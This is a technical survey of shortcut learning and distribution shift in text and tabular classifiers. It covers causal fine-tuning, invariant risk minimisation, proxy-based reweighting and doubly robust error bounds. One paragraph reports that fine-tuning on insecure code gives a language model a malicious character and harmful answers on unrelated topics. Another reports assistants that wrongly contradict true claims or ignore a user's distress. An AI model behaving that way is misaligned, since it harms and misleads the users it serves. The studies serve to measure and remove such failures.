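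Yu and colleagues describe this structure as a scaffold for designing the method and don't claim that language really has it. They deliberately chose tests that break some of the assumptions. Their proof therefore can't guarantee the results, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

The assumption about what the two copies share looks the weakest, because the frozen BERT also represents the string "amazon.xxx". When Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the frozen representation, its score fell from 87.78 to 15.26 as the agreement fell from 90% to 10%, so it was relying almost entirely on the string. Since both copies represent the string, C can capture it too. A classifier using only C did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but its score still fell to 42.25.

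A shortcut can also come from pretraining, in which case the frozen copy would pass it on as something stable. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) describes what looks like such a shortcut in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that read clinical notes without task-specific training. The model wrongly inferred drug use in 66% of cases when the note recorded alcohol use, compared with 29% when it didn't. Fine-tuning seems to have helped here, since a smaller Llama model tuned on such notes had rates of 32% and 12%.

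### How much the method helps

The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 100. Because the two labels are equally common here, F1 is close to accuracy. Each training set has 5,000 reviews per label, with a fifth of them held out for validation, and each score is an average over five runs. The stop-word tests add meaningless endings to "the" and "and" that don't refer to a website.

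| Test | Method | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source cue | Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.39 | 78.05 | 64.75 | 51.36 | 37.78 |
| | Weight averaging | 91.26 | 80.34 | 69.63 | 58.59 | 47.41 |
| | Causal Fine-Tuning | 90.59 | 80.32 | 70.08 | 59.68 | 49.22 |
| Stop words, Yelp | Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.89 | 81.89 | 71.20 | 60.23 | 49.24 |
| | Weight averaging | 92.82 | 85.18 | 77.85 | 70.33 | 62.92 |
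| | Causal Fine-Tuning | 93.03 | 84.16 | 75.83 | 67.06 | 58.40 |
| Stop words, Amazon | Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.39 | 81.61 | 70.77 | 59.97 | 49.33 |
| | Weight averaging | 92.19 | 84.01 | 75.81 | 67.66 | 59.75 |
| | Causal Fine-Tuning | 92.37 | 83.16 | 74.25 | 65.24 | 56.40 |

Causal Fine-Tuning beats ordinary fine-tuning by 11.44 points in the source-cue test when the string agrees with the label in only 10% of reviews, but scores 0.8 points lower when nothing shifts. Both models still score low after the large shift. The test sets differ only in the share of reviews with a misleading string, so each model's score falls almost linearly as that share rises, and the line gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on each kind of review. Ordinary fine-tuning gets about 98% of reviews right when the string agrees with the label and 31% when it misleads. Causal Fine-Tuning gets about 96% and 44%,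 so both do worse than chance when the string misleads.

Weight averaging is much simpler. It averages the model's weights from several points in training, which tends to improve generalisation, and it makes no assumptions about causes. It recovers most of Causal Fine-Tuning's gain in the source-cue test, and beats it in both stop-word tests at every level of agreement below 90%. In significance tests for the source cue, Yu and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two methods at 70% or 50% agreement. They left out 30% and 10% on the grounds that the margins there were very large. The margins over ordinary fine-tuning are, but those over weight averaging are only 1.1 and 1.8 points.

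They argue that the causal structure matters more as the shift gets stronger. To show this, they inserted four and then eight times as much noise in the Amazon stop-word test, and Causal Fine-Tuning beat weight averaging both times. At 10% agreement, however, its lead fell from 1.27 points with four times the noise to 0.06 points (33.11 against 33.05) with eight times. These results only weakly support the argument, because the lead shrank as the noise grew.

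The frozen copy seems to matter. When Yu and colleagues replaced it with a second copy of the tuned model, the score at 10% agreement in the source-cue test fell to 37.24, about the same as for ordinary fine-tuning. Averaging the tuned weights equally with the pretrained ones scored only 31.83, so staying close to the pretrained model is not enough on its own. The choice of features for Φ matters less. Taking them from any of four later layers instead of the embedding layer gave scores between 44 and 48, well above ordinary fine-tuning.

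The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also disappears with more data. In the stop-word setting, it became insignificant at around 7,000 reviews per label, not many more than the 5,000 in the main experiments. More data can help here because the sentiment is in the text, and a model that has learned to identify it well is less affected by a string. Yu and colleagues suggest that stronger cues might require more data. Even so, a developer with a few thousand more labelled reviews might not need the method.

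### Injected cues and natural ones

Real reviews don't contain "amazon.xxx" after every "the". Yu and colleagues defend such artificial cues by arguing that real confounders are usually unobserved, so researchers must construct one to measure how well a method handles it. They also mention that planting a cue that misleads a pretrained model can take considerable effort. The difficulty of observing real confounders is a good reason to compare methods using injected cues, but such tests can't show how often the problem occurs in practice. A later section looks at how predictors built to rely on stable relations perform on real records.

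In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for natural cues. Their system has a language model propose surface patterns that might predict the label, such as the presence of the word "never", and keeps the patterns that do. It then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. BERT used none of the 13 patterns that the system could test on two standard sets of film reviews, but it used 9 out of 10 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

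The result for film reviews offers limited reassurance. The 13 patterns were mostly sentiment words, which belong to the task, and Ravuru and Srivastava point out that their system can't detect shortcuts based on topic or style. It would therefore miss a model that recognised Yelp reviews by their style. But their results do show that a correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model relies on it. An "always" or "every" in one sentence and a "never" or "no" in the other raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold, yet neither of the two models they tested used this pattern.

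### Larger models and unknown shortcuts

Models larger than BERT pick up planted cues too. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on film reviews with a marker that appeared in every negative review and no positive one. On test reviews where the marker was no longer informative, the model's accuracy was about 51%, down from about 87% before fine-tuning.

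If developers know the cue, they can name it in the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low one. The test data reversed the pattern. They added an instruction to the training prompts to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance, and left it out at test time. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Presumably the prompt supplied the pattern, so the model did not have to learn it. Instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food, worked much worse.

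When the cue is unknown, a method has to assume something about what a shortcut looks like inside the model. Sun and Troitskii split the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights into components ordered by size, and discard the smaller ones. Like weight averaging, their method needs no labels for the cue. It narrowed the gap between the groups that the shortcut helps and those it harms by 23% to 68% on four datasets with natural shortcuts and three models of up to 7 billion parameters, while reducing accuracy by less than two points.

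Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the shortcut in the largest component instead. They study fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. In their account, the confounder is the intent behind the dataset. Its creators asked for code from someone hiding malicious aims, so the model learns the malicious character along with the code. In an earlier experiment they cite, the same code with an educational framing didn't have this effect. Their method fine-tunes the model once to find the largest component, then starts again while blocking changes in that direction. In a 32-billion-parameter model, this removed all the harmful answers they measured and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task.

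Each approach may be right for its own case. All the insecure code examples have the same malicious character, so the examples' effects on the weights add up, whereas a natural cue in a comment dataset applies to only some of the comments. The fine-tuning techniques also differ. But a developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't easily tell which case applies, and blocking the wrong component could remove part of what the model was meant to learn.

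### Shortcuts in commercial models

Most people now use general-purpose models without fine-tuning them, so it matters whether these models have learned shortcuts from their developers' training data. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested for a shortcut based on grammar. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts from several subject areas, giving each area its own sentence pattern, defined by the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. When they asked for the same facts in another area's pattern, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 in the 1-billion-parameter model and by a similar amount, from 0.94 to 0.40, in the 13-billion-parameter model.

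Shaib and colleagues also report drops in models they hadn't trained. When they reworded sentiment prompts with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on templates they classed as familiar and 0.36 on the others, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both. This evidence is weaker, partly because, as they acknowledge, they don't know whether GPT-4o was trained on these templates and they tested no reasoning models. They also classed a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, so the unfamiliar ones were those it had already got wrong. Some drop would be likely even if grammar played no role.

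In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models, two of them reasoning models, how far they agreed with 4,800 statements, and varied only the stated author. On international relations, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement was 24 points lower when the author was "a person from China" than when the prompt named no author. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the difference was under 3 points. The experiment shows that a source label can change a model's judgement of identical text, but it does not show whether the models learned this from a correlation in their training data.

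*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence linking such behaviour to training data. Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant using many separate datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. The dataset a prompt came from is then a hidden variable, much like the website in the review example. In the public training data of the open model Tülu 3, about 85% of the prompts containing the word "elucidate" come from a single coding dataset, and the finished model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code.

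Tülu 3 also learned from about 250 examples to reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. It then denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although he did. Murray and colleagues retrained the model on different data mixtures and found that it rejected fewer true claims when they removed these examples or added similar questions with true premises. Adding true premises makes the question's form less predictive of the answer, much as balancing did for the hospital notes.

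They found similar behaviour in commercial models from late 2025, whose training data is secret. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13. An automated search for prompts that trigger unwarranted contradictions succeeded in 52% of its final attempts on Haiku 4.5 and 9% on the larger Claude Opus 4.5. These figures show how easily a search can find such failures, and ordinary users would meet them far less often. Opus 4.5 did worse than Haiku 4.5 in a search for replies that stick to the task and ignore a user's distress, with a rate of 39% compared with 12%.

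## Inferring the missing variable from proxies

American states set some of their own rules for who can receive food stamps, a public benefit for buying groceries. A model that uses a household's records to predict whether it receives food stamps can therefore do well in the states it was trained on and badly in others. The records may list income and household size but omit the state's policies. Sometimes they include a proxy, a variable that gives partial information about those policies. Several methods use proxies to estimate how the hidden variable differs in the target distribution and to correct the predictions.

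Suppose a state's economic policies affect both people's incomes and who qualifies for food stamps. A state with different policies then has a different mix of incomes, a different share of recipients, and a different chance that someone with a given income receives food stamps. Because all three shift, correcting for covariate shift or label shift alone is not enough.

### Invariant risk minimisation

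One response is to look for relations that hold in every state and ignore the rest. The best-known version is invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It splits the predictor into two parts. The first, φ, turns the input into a representation, and the second, f, turns the representation into a prediction. With R^e for the average error in setting e, the method solves

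minimise Σ_e R^e(f∘φ), where f must also minimise R^e(f∘φ) in each setting e separately

The condition means that, given the representation, fitting a separate f to any one state would not improve performance in that state. In practice, developers replace the condition with a penalty and choose its strength.

Meeting this condition can throw away useful information. Suppose a household earning $30,000 has a 60% chance of receiving food stamps in generous states and a 10% chance in strict ones. If the representation includes income, the best f differs between the two kinds of state. φ therefore has to drop or blur income, even though income predicts receipt well within every state.

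*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about medical tests. A positive result means less if the disease is rare among patients of the same background. Anything in the input that reveals the background helps, provided the model uses the disease's current rate among such patients. The paper's method corrects for changes in this rate when the training data include the variable, as the hospital notes did. On coloured digits and chest X-rays, ordinarily trained models got steadily worse as the link between that variable and the label moved away from its training value, while invariant models performed about the same throughout. The corrected model did better than the invariant ones, especially when the link was strong, because a strong link is informative in either direction.

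### Ordinary training on eight sets of records

Reddy and colleagues compared invariant and ordinary training on eight datasets covering food stamps, income, public health insurance, unemployment, hospital readmission, diabetes, high blood pressure and students' answers in an online tutoring system. The shifted test data come from different places or groups than the training data.

Two of the five models, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a plain neural network, used ordinary training. The others were invariant risk minimisation; Group DRO, which minimises the error in the worst setting; and VREx, which penalises differences in error between settings. Each model was also evaluated with fewer variables. The "causal" set contains only variables with a well-established influence on the outcome, and the "arguably causal" set adds probable causes. The table shows average accuracy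 in percent.

| Method | All variables, no shift | All variables, after shift | Arguably causal, after shift | Causal only, after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.22 | 77.00 | 76.72 | 69.92 |
| Neural network | 83.64 | 73.29 | 73.84 | 69.70 |
| Group DRO | 78.40 | 72.28 | 73.49 | 69.61 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 71.17 | 64.89 | 62.96 | 61.21 |
| VREx | 59.74 | 63.06 | 63.53 | 56.62 |

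XGBoost with ordinary training beats invariant risk minimisation by 12 points after the shift. Part of that gap comes from comparing decision trees with a neural network, but the neural network with ordinary training still beats invariant risk minimisation by 8 points. Two of the datasets have only one training setting, so an invariant method has nothing to compare.

These scores are averages over five random choices of hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training. This puts methods that need careful tuning at a disadvantage, and invariant risk minimisation depends heavily on the strength of its penalty. In an appendix, Reddy and colleagues tuned three of the methods on five datasets, trying 100 combinations for each. Even with tuning, invariant risk minimisation scored only 65.48% after the shift, compared with 80.89% for the neural network and 79.64% for Group DRO.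 XGBoost was not part of this comparison.

The tuned results also suggest that the invariant method often failed to train. On diabetes, its accuracy averaged 43% across five runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points. On food stamps, income and unemployment, all five runs gave the same accuracy to two decimal places, as they would if the model had given every household the same answer. This can happen because the penalty is too strong or because no useful relation in the data is stable. The scores don't show which was the cause, so they are better evidence against using the method on such records than for the theory of why it fails.

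XGBoost reached 77.00% accuracy with all the variables and 69.92% with only the causal ones. Almost all of this gain came from the probable causes, which raised accuracy to 76.72% when added to the causal variables. The remaining variables added 0.28 points for XGBoost and slightly reduced the accuracy of three other methods. The result mostly shows that being too strict about what counts as a cause lowers accuracy. Strictness also didn't make XGBoost more stable. Its accuracy fell by 11 points after the shift with only the causal variables and by 8 points with all of them.

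Reddy and colleagues found every type of shift in all eight datasets and took this as a sign of hidden confounding, but the same pattern can arise without it. If states differ in income for one reason and in their eligibility rules for another, the inputs, the labels and the relation between them all shift even though no hidden variable affects both the inputs and the labels. The measurements are also doubtful. In seven datasets, the estimated change in the relation between inputs and labels is between 1.88 and 2.13, but it is measured as mutual information, which cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no label.

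They also offer a proof that, under hidden confounding, a model should learn relations specific to each setting. The proof assumes that when the inputs cause the outcome, knowing the inputs never makes the outcome more informative about the setting. That is false if, for example, a feature raises the chance of receipt in one state and lowers it in another. The advice still seems reasonable. In their simulation of Simpson's paradox, the regression found the right direction once it was given each setting's summary statistics, such as the mean and spread of the input. Adding a proxy, a variable that depended on the hidden confounder, improved the predictions further.

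### Reweighting the predictions

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, consider a population with hidden subgroups. They assume that the subgroups become more or less common in the target but that everything within each subgroup stays the same. If u is the subgroup, p refers to the source and q to the target, the correct prediction in the target is

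q(y | x) ∝ Σ_u p(y | x, u) · p(u | x) · q(u) / p(u)

The first factor is the prediction for each subgroup, and the second is the probability of that subgroup given the input. The ratio q(u)/p(u) is how much more common the subgroup has become. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Estimating the ratio doesn't require labels from the target. Suppose every household lives under either generous or strict rules, and 20% of the source households live under generous ones. A classifier that predicts the rules from the records predicts "generous" for 70% of the households under generous rules and 10% of those under strict rules. On the unlabelled records from the target, it predicts "generous" 58% of the time. If a share s of the target households live under generous rules, then 0.7s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.58, so s = 0.8. Generous rules are therefore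 four times as common in the target as in the source, and strict rules are a quarter as common.

Suppose a household in the source is equally likely to live under generous or strict rules. Its chance of receiving food stamps is 70% under generous rules and 20% under strict ones, so the source prediction is 45%. In the target, the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.5 × 4 = 2 for generous rules and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for strict ones. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 94% and 6%, and the prediction rises to 0.94 × 0.7 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 67%. This method keeps the information that the records contain about the rules and updates what it implies, whereas back-door adjustment would have removed that information.

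The example assumes that the developer knows how the classifier behaves under each kind of rules. If nobody recorded the rules, this knowledge has to come from a proxy. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting employment when disability is hidden and public health insurance is one of the proxies. Suppose that 80% of disabled people and 20% of others have public insurance. If half the people with a certain kind of record have public insurance, then half the people with that kind of record are disabled.

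The method can find the 80% and the 20% without data on who is disabled if some records make it almost certain that a person is disabled and others make it almost certain that a person is not. The highest and lowest insurance rates in the data are then the rates for the two groups. The method also assumes that, within each group, insurance is unrelated to the rest of the record. This second assumption looks doubtful here, because nearly all Americans over 65 have public insurance, disabled or not. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) treats estimating causal effects as a similar problem, in which the observed data are a mixture whose hidden components must be recovered.

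### What each method requires

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' method requires a proxy and a concept in the source data, but only the inputs in the target data. A concept is a summary that carries all of the input's influence on the outcome within each subgroup. For example, a doctor's summary of a patient's raw measurements might carry all of their influence on the diagnosis. They acknowledge that these assumptions are usually untestable because the subgroup is hidden.

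Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid estimating the hidden variable. They look for a "bridge" function h of the proxy w and the concept c whose average matches the expected outcome in the source:

E[Y | c, x] = Σ_w h(w, c) · p(w | c, x)

The proxies and concepts in the target reflect the new distribution of the hidden variable, so averaging the same h over them gives the corrected prediction. This requires collecting proxies and concepts in the target too. The hidden variable can be continuous. If there are no concepts, several labelled sources can replace them, but the hidden variable must then be discrete, with no more values than there are sources.

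Prashant and colleagues need either one discrete proxy or several sources, only one of which needs labels. They don't use concepts. Their model is a mixture of experts, a network with shared lower layers and a separate final layer, or expert, for each value of the hidden variable. It weights each expert's prediction by the probability of that expert's value given the input. When the target differs, the method changes only these weights, as in the worked example.

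They prove that the error in the recovered probabilities shrinks to zero as the clearest inputs for each hidden value come closer to identifying that value with certainty. They argue that inputs with many informative features tend to provide this certainty. Text has many such features, so the method might suit it. But if every input revealed the hidden variable completely, p(y | x) would be the same in the source and the target, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out, and there would be nothing to correct. The method is therefore useful only when some inputs clearly reveal the hidden variable and many others do not.

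All three methods need a proxy, or a set of sources, informative enough to distinguish the values of the hidden variable. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) relax this requirement in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*. They group hidden values that the proxy can't distinguish, and prove that the correct prediction is still recoverable if the sources mix these groups in sufficiently different ways. In their example, an inspector rates drone manufacturers but can't tell some levels of quality apart. The differences the inspector misses must not affect the outcome. If two quality levels get the same rating but one makes drones fly much faster, no number of sources is guaranteed to help.

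| Method | Source data | Target data | Hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Labels, a proxy and a concept | Inputs | Discrete |
| Tsai and colleagues, with concepts | Labels, a proxy and a concept | Inputs, proxies and concepts | Discrete or continuous |
| Tsai and colleagues, several sources | Labels and proxies from each source | Inputs and proxies | Discrete |
| Prashant and colleagues | Labels, plus a discrete proxy or inputs from other sources | Inputs | Discrete |
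| Rahiminasab and colleagues | Labels and imperfect proxies from varied sources | Inputs, some proxies and a few labels | Discrete or continuous |

All of these methods assume that the outcome depends on the inputs and the hidden variable in the same way in the source and the target. They would fail for a state with a kind of rule that no training state has. A developer with neither a proxy nor a set of varied sources can at best bound the error, as a later section explains.

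### How well the corrections work

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. One subgroup made up 10% of the source and 90% of the target, and the proxy was noisy. They used the same ranking score as the study of brain scans, where guessing scores 0.5. In the target, a model without any correction scored 0.69, their method scored 0.81, and a version given the hidden variable scored 0.92. Standard reweighting for covariate shift scored only 0.33, so correcting for the wrong kind of shift can be worse than not correcting at all.

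Prashant and colleagues used US census records and hid one recorded variable, such as disability or state, from their model. In the first three tasks below, the hidden variable's minority value made up 5% of the training data and 95% of the test data. In the other two, the training data came mostly from California and 90% of the test data came from Puerto Rico. The table shows accuracy in percent after the shift.

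| Task | Hidden variable | Source of information about it | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Prashant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | Insurance and independent living | 67.0 | 66.3 | 70.9 |
| Public insurance | Age | Simulated proxy | 77.6 | 78.0 | 80.9 |
| Long commute | State | Simulated proxy | 55.2 | 56.2 | 65.8 |
| Income | State | Several sources | 80.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
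| Same address as last year | State | Several sources | 75.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |

The average gain over ordinary training is about 5 points. The largest gain is in a task with a simulated proxy, which presumably fits the method's assumptions better than a real one would. In the employment task, which uses real proxies, the gain is 4 points, and VREx comes within a point of the new method. Still, invariant risk minimisation did about as well as ordinary training, even though it had the true hidden variable during training. This supports the idea that adapting to a shift works better than looking for relations that hold despite it.

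Poor proxies can cancel these gains. Rahiminasab and colleagues compared methods on simulated data with a discrete but imperfect proxy. Under the largest shift, their own method had a squared error of 0.22, compared with 0.47 for Prashant and colleagues' method. Training on a few labelled examples from the target gave an error of 0.28, and it beat Prashant and colleagues' method at every size of shift. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Prashant and colleagues assume a discrete hidden variable and this one was continuous. Rahiminasab and colleagues' method also used target labels and chose which cases to query, while the others got random ones. For a developer with a weak proxy, though, labelling a few examples from the target looks like the safer use of time.

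### Tests on text

Most of this evidence comes from tables, images and simulated data, and none of the four proxy papers predicts an outcome from text. The closest is an experiment by Tsai and colleagues on chest X-rays, in which the radiologist's written report served as the concept and the patient's age as the proxy. The model had to predict whether an X-ray was free of findings after the relationship between that label and the patient's sex had changed. The correction recovered much of the lost performance. But the labels came from the reports, so having the reports in the target was almost like having the labels. The version that used several sources and no reports barely improved on pooling the data.

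The best direct test on text is older and uses a simpler approach. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, returned to the task of predicting from tweets whether someone lives in New York or Los Angeles, but assumed that the users' gender was unknown. They trained a second classifier on other users, whose gender was known, and applied back-door adjustment using the genders it predicted.

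Using the raw guesses gave little benefit. Wrong guesses make gender look less strongly linked to city than it really is, so the model underestimates how much it has to adjust. Landeiro and Culotta therefore estimated the true correlation r from the observed one r′, using the variance of gender, V_z, and the variance of the classifier's errors, V_e:

r = r′ · √(1 + V_e / V_z)

They then changed some of the guesses until the correlation in the data matched r. Under the most extreme shifts, this correction raised the F1 score by 10 to 15 points and came close to the results with the true gender. The correction worked with a gender classifier whose own F1 score was only 0.78. When the classifier's score fell below about 0.65, the correction did worse than using the raw guesses.

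The newer methods need a proxy that is unrelated to the text once the hidden variable is known, so a guess based on the text doesn't qualify. Guessing from the text works because the other users' gender labels supply information that the main dataset lacks. To use the newer methods, a developer working with text would need a proxy from outside the text, such as an account's settings or the time of posting.

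It is also unclear how often text classifiers need this kind of correction. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applied a diagnostic test to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The test looked for groups making up at least 5% of the comments in which accuracy had dropped by more than five percentage points. It detected such a drop due to changes in which comments people wrote (p = 0.00), but found no evidence of one due to changes in how comments related to their labels (p = 0.83). This result doesn't rule out smaller changes, or larger ones in other collections, but it is a reason to run such a test on a sample of labelled target texts before collecting proxies.

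## Bounding the error when the missing variable cannot be recovered

Suppose a company wants to use its classifier for urgent complaints in a second country. It has labelled complaints from the first country but only unlabelled ones from the second. The classifier makes more mistakes with customers who have complained before, but neither dataset records who has or contains a proxy for it, so the methods in the previous section don't work. The company can't calculate the classifier's error rate in the second country, but it can calculate how high that rate could be if the missing variable had a given strength. Lin and colleagues derived the formula by adapting a theorem from econometrics.

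The formula works with any loss ℓ, a score for each prediction that is higher for worse predictions. Here the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the error rate. The company wants to know

L = E_Q[ℓ(Y, X; f)]

where f is the classifier and E_Q is an average over the target distribution. It has the texts X from the target but not the labels Y.

### Estimating the target error from source labels

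One difference between the countries, the mix of complaint topics, is visible in the texts. Half the source complaints are about billing and half about delivery, while in the target 20% are about billing and 80% about delivery. The classifier gets 10% of billing complaints and 40% of delivery complaints wrong, so its error rate is 25% in the source and 34% in the target.

The company can correct for this by reweighting. The density ratio α(X) = Q(X)/P(X) is how much more common a text is in the target than in the source. It is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for billing complaints and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for delivery complaints. Weighting each source complaint by its ratio gives the right answer using only source labels:

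E_P[α·ℓ] = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.34

Real texts come in more than two kinds, so developers have to estimate the ratio, often by training a second classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If the two samples are the same size and a text looks four times as likely to come from the target as from the source, its ratio is 4. The estimate becomes unstable when a text looks almost certain to come from the target, because the developer then divides by a number close to zero. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts* (Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues, 2023) avoids the division by choosing the function α that minimises E_P[α²] − 2E_Q[α]. The true ratio minimises this expression.

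The company could also train a model g to predict the loss from the text, then average its predictions over the target texts. The doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches:

L_DR = E_Q[g] + E_P[α·(ℓ − g)]

The first term is the average predicted loss on the target texts. The second uses the labelled source texts to measure the error in those predictions, with more weight on texts that are common in the target. The table shows what happens if the loss model wrongly predicts 20% for every complaint, if the ratio is wrongly set to 1 for every complaint, or if both errors occur.

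| Loss model | Density ratio | Average prediction on target | Correction from source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 34% | 0 | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | 34% | 0 | 34% |
| Wrong | Right | 20% | +14 points | 34% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20% | +5 points | 25% |

The estimate is right if either the loss model or the ratio is right. When both are wrong, it is off by the average product of their errors. In the last row, the loss model is off by 0.1 for billing and −0.2 for delivery, and the ratio is off by 0.6 and −0.6. The products are 0.06 and 0.12, which average 0.09, the difference between 25% and 34%. When both errors are small, their product is much smaller than either one, and both tend to shrink as the company collects more data.

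### What happens when both parts lack the same variable

Setting topic aside, let Z be the unrecorded variable, equal to 0 for customers complaining for the first time and 1 for returning customers. The classifier gets 10% of complaints wrong when Z = 0 and 50% when Z = 1. Complaints in the source are split equally between the two groups, but 90% of those in the target come from returning customers. The true error rate in the target is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 46%.

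Suppose the text contains no information about Z. Complaints from the two countries look the same, so every complaint gets a ratio of 1. The best possible loss model predicts the source average, 30%, for every complaint. The doubly robust estimate is therefore also 30%, and more data won't change it, because the ratio and the loss model are already as accurate as they can be without Z.

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, analyse this kind of failure by comparing "long" and "short" versions of each part, the names economists use for regressions with and without the omitted variable. In the language-model version, the long loss model g and the long ratio α use the full text X and the outside variables Z, while the short ones, g_s and α_s, use only the representation h(X). A developer can estimate only the short versions.

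Lin and colleagues make two assumptions about the long versions. The expected loss for a given X and Z has to be the same in the source and the target, and the long ratio has to be finite, so every combination of text and outside variables that occurs in the target must be possible in the source. Under these assumptions the long estimate equals the true target loss L. With exact models, the correction terms average zero, and the two estimates simplify to

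L = E_P[g·α] and L_s = E_P[g_s·α_s]

To compare them, write g as g_s + (g − g_s) and α as α_s + (α − α_s), then multiply out. This gives four terms. One is the short estimate. Two others multiply a short version by a long-minus-short difference, and they average zero, because among texts with the same representation the long versions average out to the short ones. Only the last term is left:

L − L_s = E_P[(g − g_s)·(α − α_s)]

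The short estimate is therefore wrong by the average product of two errors, one in predicting the loss and one in the density ratio. Here is the calculation for the complaints.

| | First complaint (Z = 0) | Returning customer (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss, long | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Predicted loss, short | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Difference | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Density ratio, long | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 |
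| Density ratio, short | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Product of the differences | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Half the source complaints are in each column, so the average product is 0.16, which is exactly the gap between 30% and 46%.

This generalises the two conditions for omitted variable bias in regression. A missing variable causes no bias if it doesn't help predict the loss beyond what the representation already does, or if it is equally common in both distributions among texts with the same representation. The short estimate can also be too high. If 90% of the target complaints were first complaints, the true error rate would be 14%, compared with the short estimate of 30%.

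The variable has to be missing from the representation that g_s and α_s use, which need not be the one that f uses. For example, a company can evaluate a large commercial model using a small open model to represent the texts. The small model's representation may then omit something that the large model uses.

### From the gap to a bound

Nobody can calculate the gap, since it depends on the long versions. But an average product can't exceed the typical sizes of the two quantities multiplied together, and it reaches that limit only if the two are perfectly correlated. Splitting each size into a part that the data reveal and a part that they don't gives

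|L − L_s| = |ρ| · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The formula becomes a bound when the developer replaces the unknown factors with upper limits.

| Factor | Meaning | Where it comes from | Value for the complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error of the short model in predicting the loss | Estimated from source data | 0.46 |
| ν | Typical size of the short density ratio | Estimated from source and target texts | 1 |
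| C_Y | How much of the remaining variation in loss the omitted variables explain | Assumed | 0.44 |
| C_D | How much the omitted variables add to the variation in the density ratio | Assumed | 0.8 |
| ρ | Correlation between the two differences | Assumed | 1 |

In symbols, σ² = E_P[(ℓ − g_s)²] and ν² = E_P[α_s²]. The two measures of explanatory power are

C_Y² = E_P[(g − g_s)²] / σ² and C_D² = (E_P[α²] − ν²) / ν²

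For the complaints, C_Y² is 0.19, so knowing who had complained before would explain 19% of the variation in mistakes that the text leaves unexplained. Multiplying the five values in the table gives 0.16 again.

Lin and colleagues call σ² the fidelity and ν² the overlap, although low values are better for both. A σ near zero means the representation predicts the loss almost perfectly and leaves little for an omitted variable to explain. A large ν means a few source texts receive most of the weight because the source contains little that resembles the target.

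Anyone applying the formula should take the definition of ρ from Chernozhukov and colleagues, who use the ordinary correlation, between −1 and 1. Lin and colleagues define ρ as the squared correlation, but then use it in the bound as if it were the plain one. With a correlation of 0.5, following their definition would halve the result, and the "bound" would be smaller than the actual gap. They also write the worst case as the long estimate plus the product, but the long estimate is the unknown quantity, so they evidently mean the short one:

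worst case = L_s + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The correlation matters because a variable can influence the loss and shift a great deal without causing any bias. Suppose the customers fall into three groups, with few, some or many past complaints, and error rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. Each group makes up a third of the source, but the target is 45% few, 10% some and 45% many. The overall error rate is 30% in both the source and the target. The larger share of customers with many complaints raises the error rate as much as the larger share with few complaints lowers it, so ρ is zero.

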